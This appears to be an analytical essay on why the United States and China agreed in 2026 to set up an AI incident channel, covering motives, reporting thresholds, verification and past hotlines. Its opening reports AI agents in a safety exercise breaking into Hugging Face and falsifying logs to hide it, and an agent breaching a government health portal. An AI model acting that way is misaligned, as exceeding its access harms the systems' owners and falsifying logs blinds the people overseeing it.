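The AI incidents of 2026 explain some of the talks better than the American lead does. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI systems, and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents like these. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports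 that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met.

Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue in May, before the incidents, so the incidents cannot explain why the talks began. But newer systems had by then made the danger easier to imagine. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted before the Beijing summit that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese systems would probably soon be able to do the same. Bessent had also warned that AI could be used to attack American banks. On this reading, the narrowing gap helped persuade Washington to talk, because there is more reason to negotiate with a rival that is about to acquire a dangerous capability than with one that is far behind.

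Trump also had domestic reasons for caution. According to KJZZ, the promise of joint guardrails was a new move for him and came amid growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

Neither explanation accounts for the 2024 Geneva meeting, which took place without any comparable incident and before Chinese systems had come so close to American ones on cyber tasks. A general wish to manage the relationship was evidently enough to start talks. The incidents seem to have given the talks a practical purpose that they lacked in 2024.

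The two governments have yet to set most of the channel's rules. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chan expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

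Using an incident channel to distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks raises the problem of verification. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asks how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. If two of every ten intrusions were deliberate and the responsible government always said it was an accident, the victim would learn nothing from the message, and the chance that any given intrusion was deliberate would still be one in five. If the government also had to hand over activity logs, and these exposed half of the false claims, only one in nine of the remaining claims would be false. But the logs could reveal how its systems work and what they can do. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

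As the leader in AI, the United States may for now have more to disclose than China. The agents in the Hugging Face and Australian incidents were built on American systems, although Bessent blamed Chinese systems for the AI attacks that people see. If the most capable systems cause the most serious accidents, the United States will often have to explain what happened. China would learn about American failures. Washington helped to design the channel but might become more reluctant than Beijing to use it.

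A government can also easily suspend a channel, as Beijing did with a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss better ways of communicating in a crisis, and the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.
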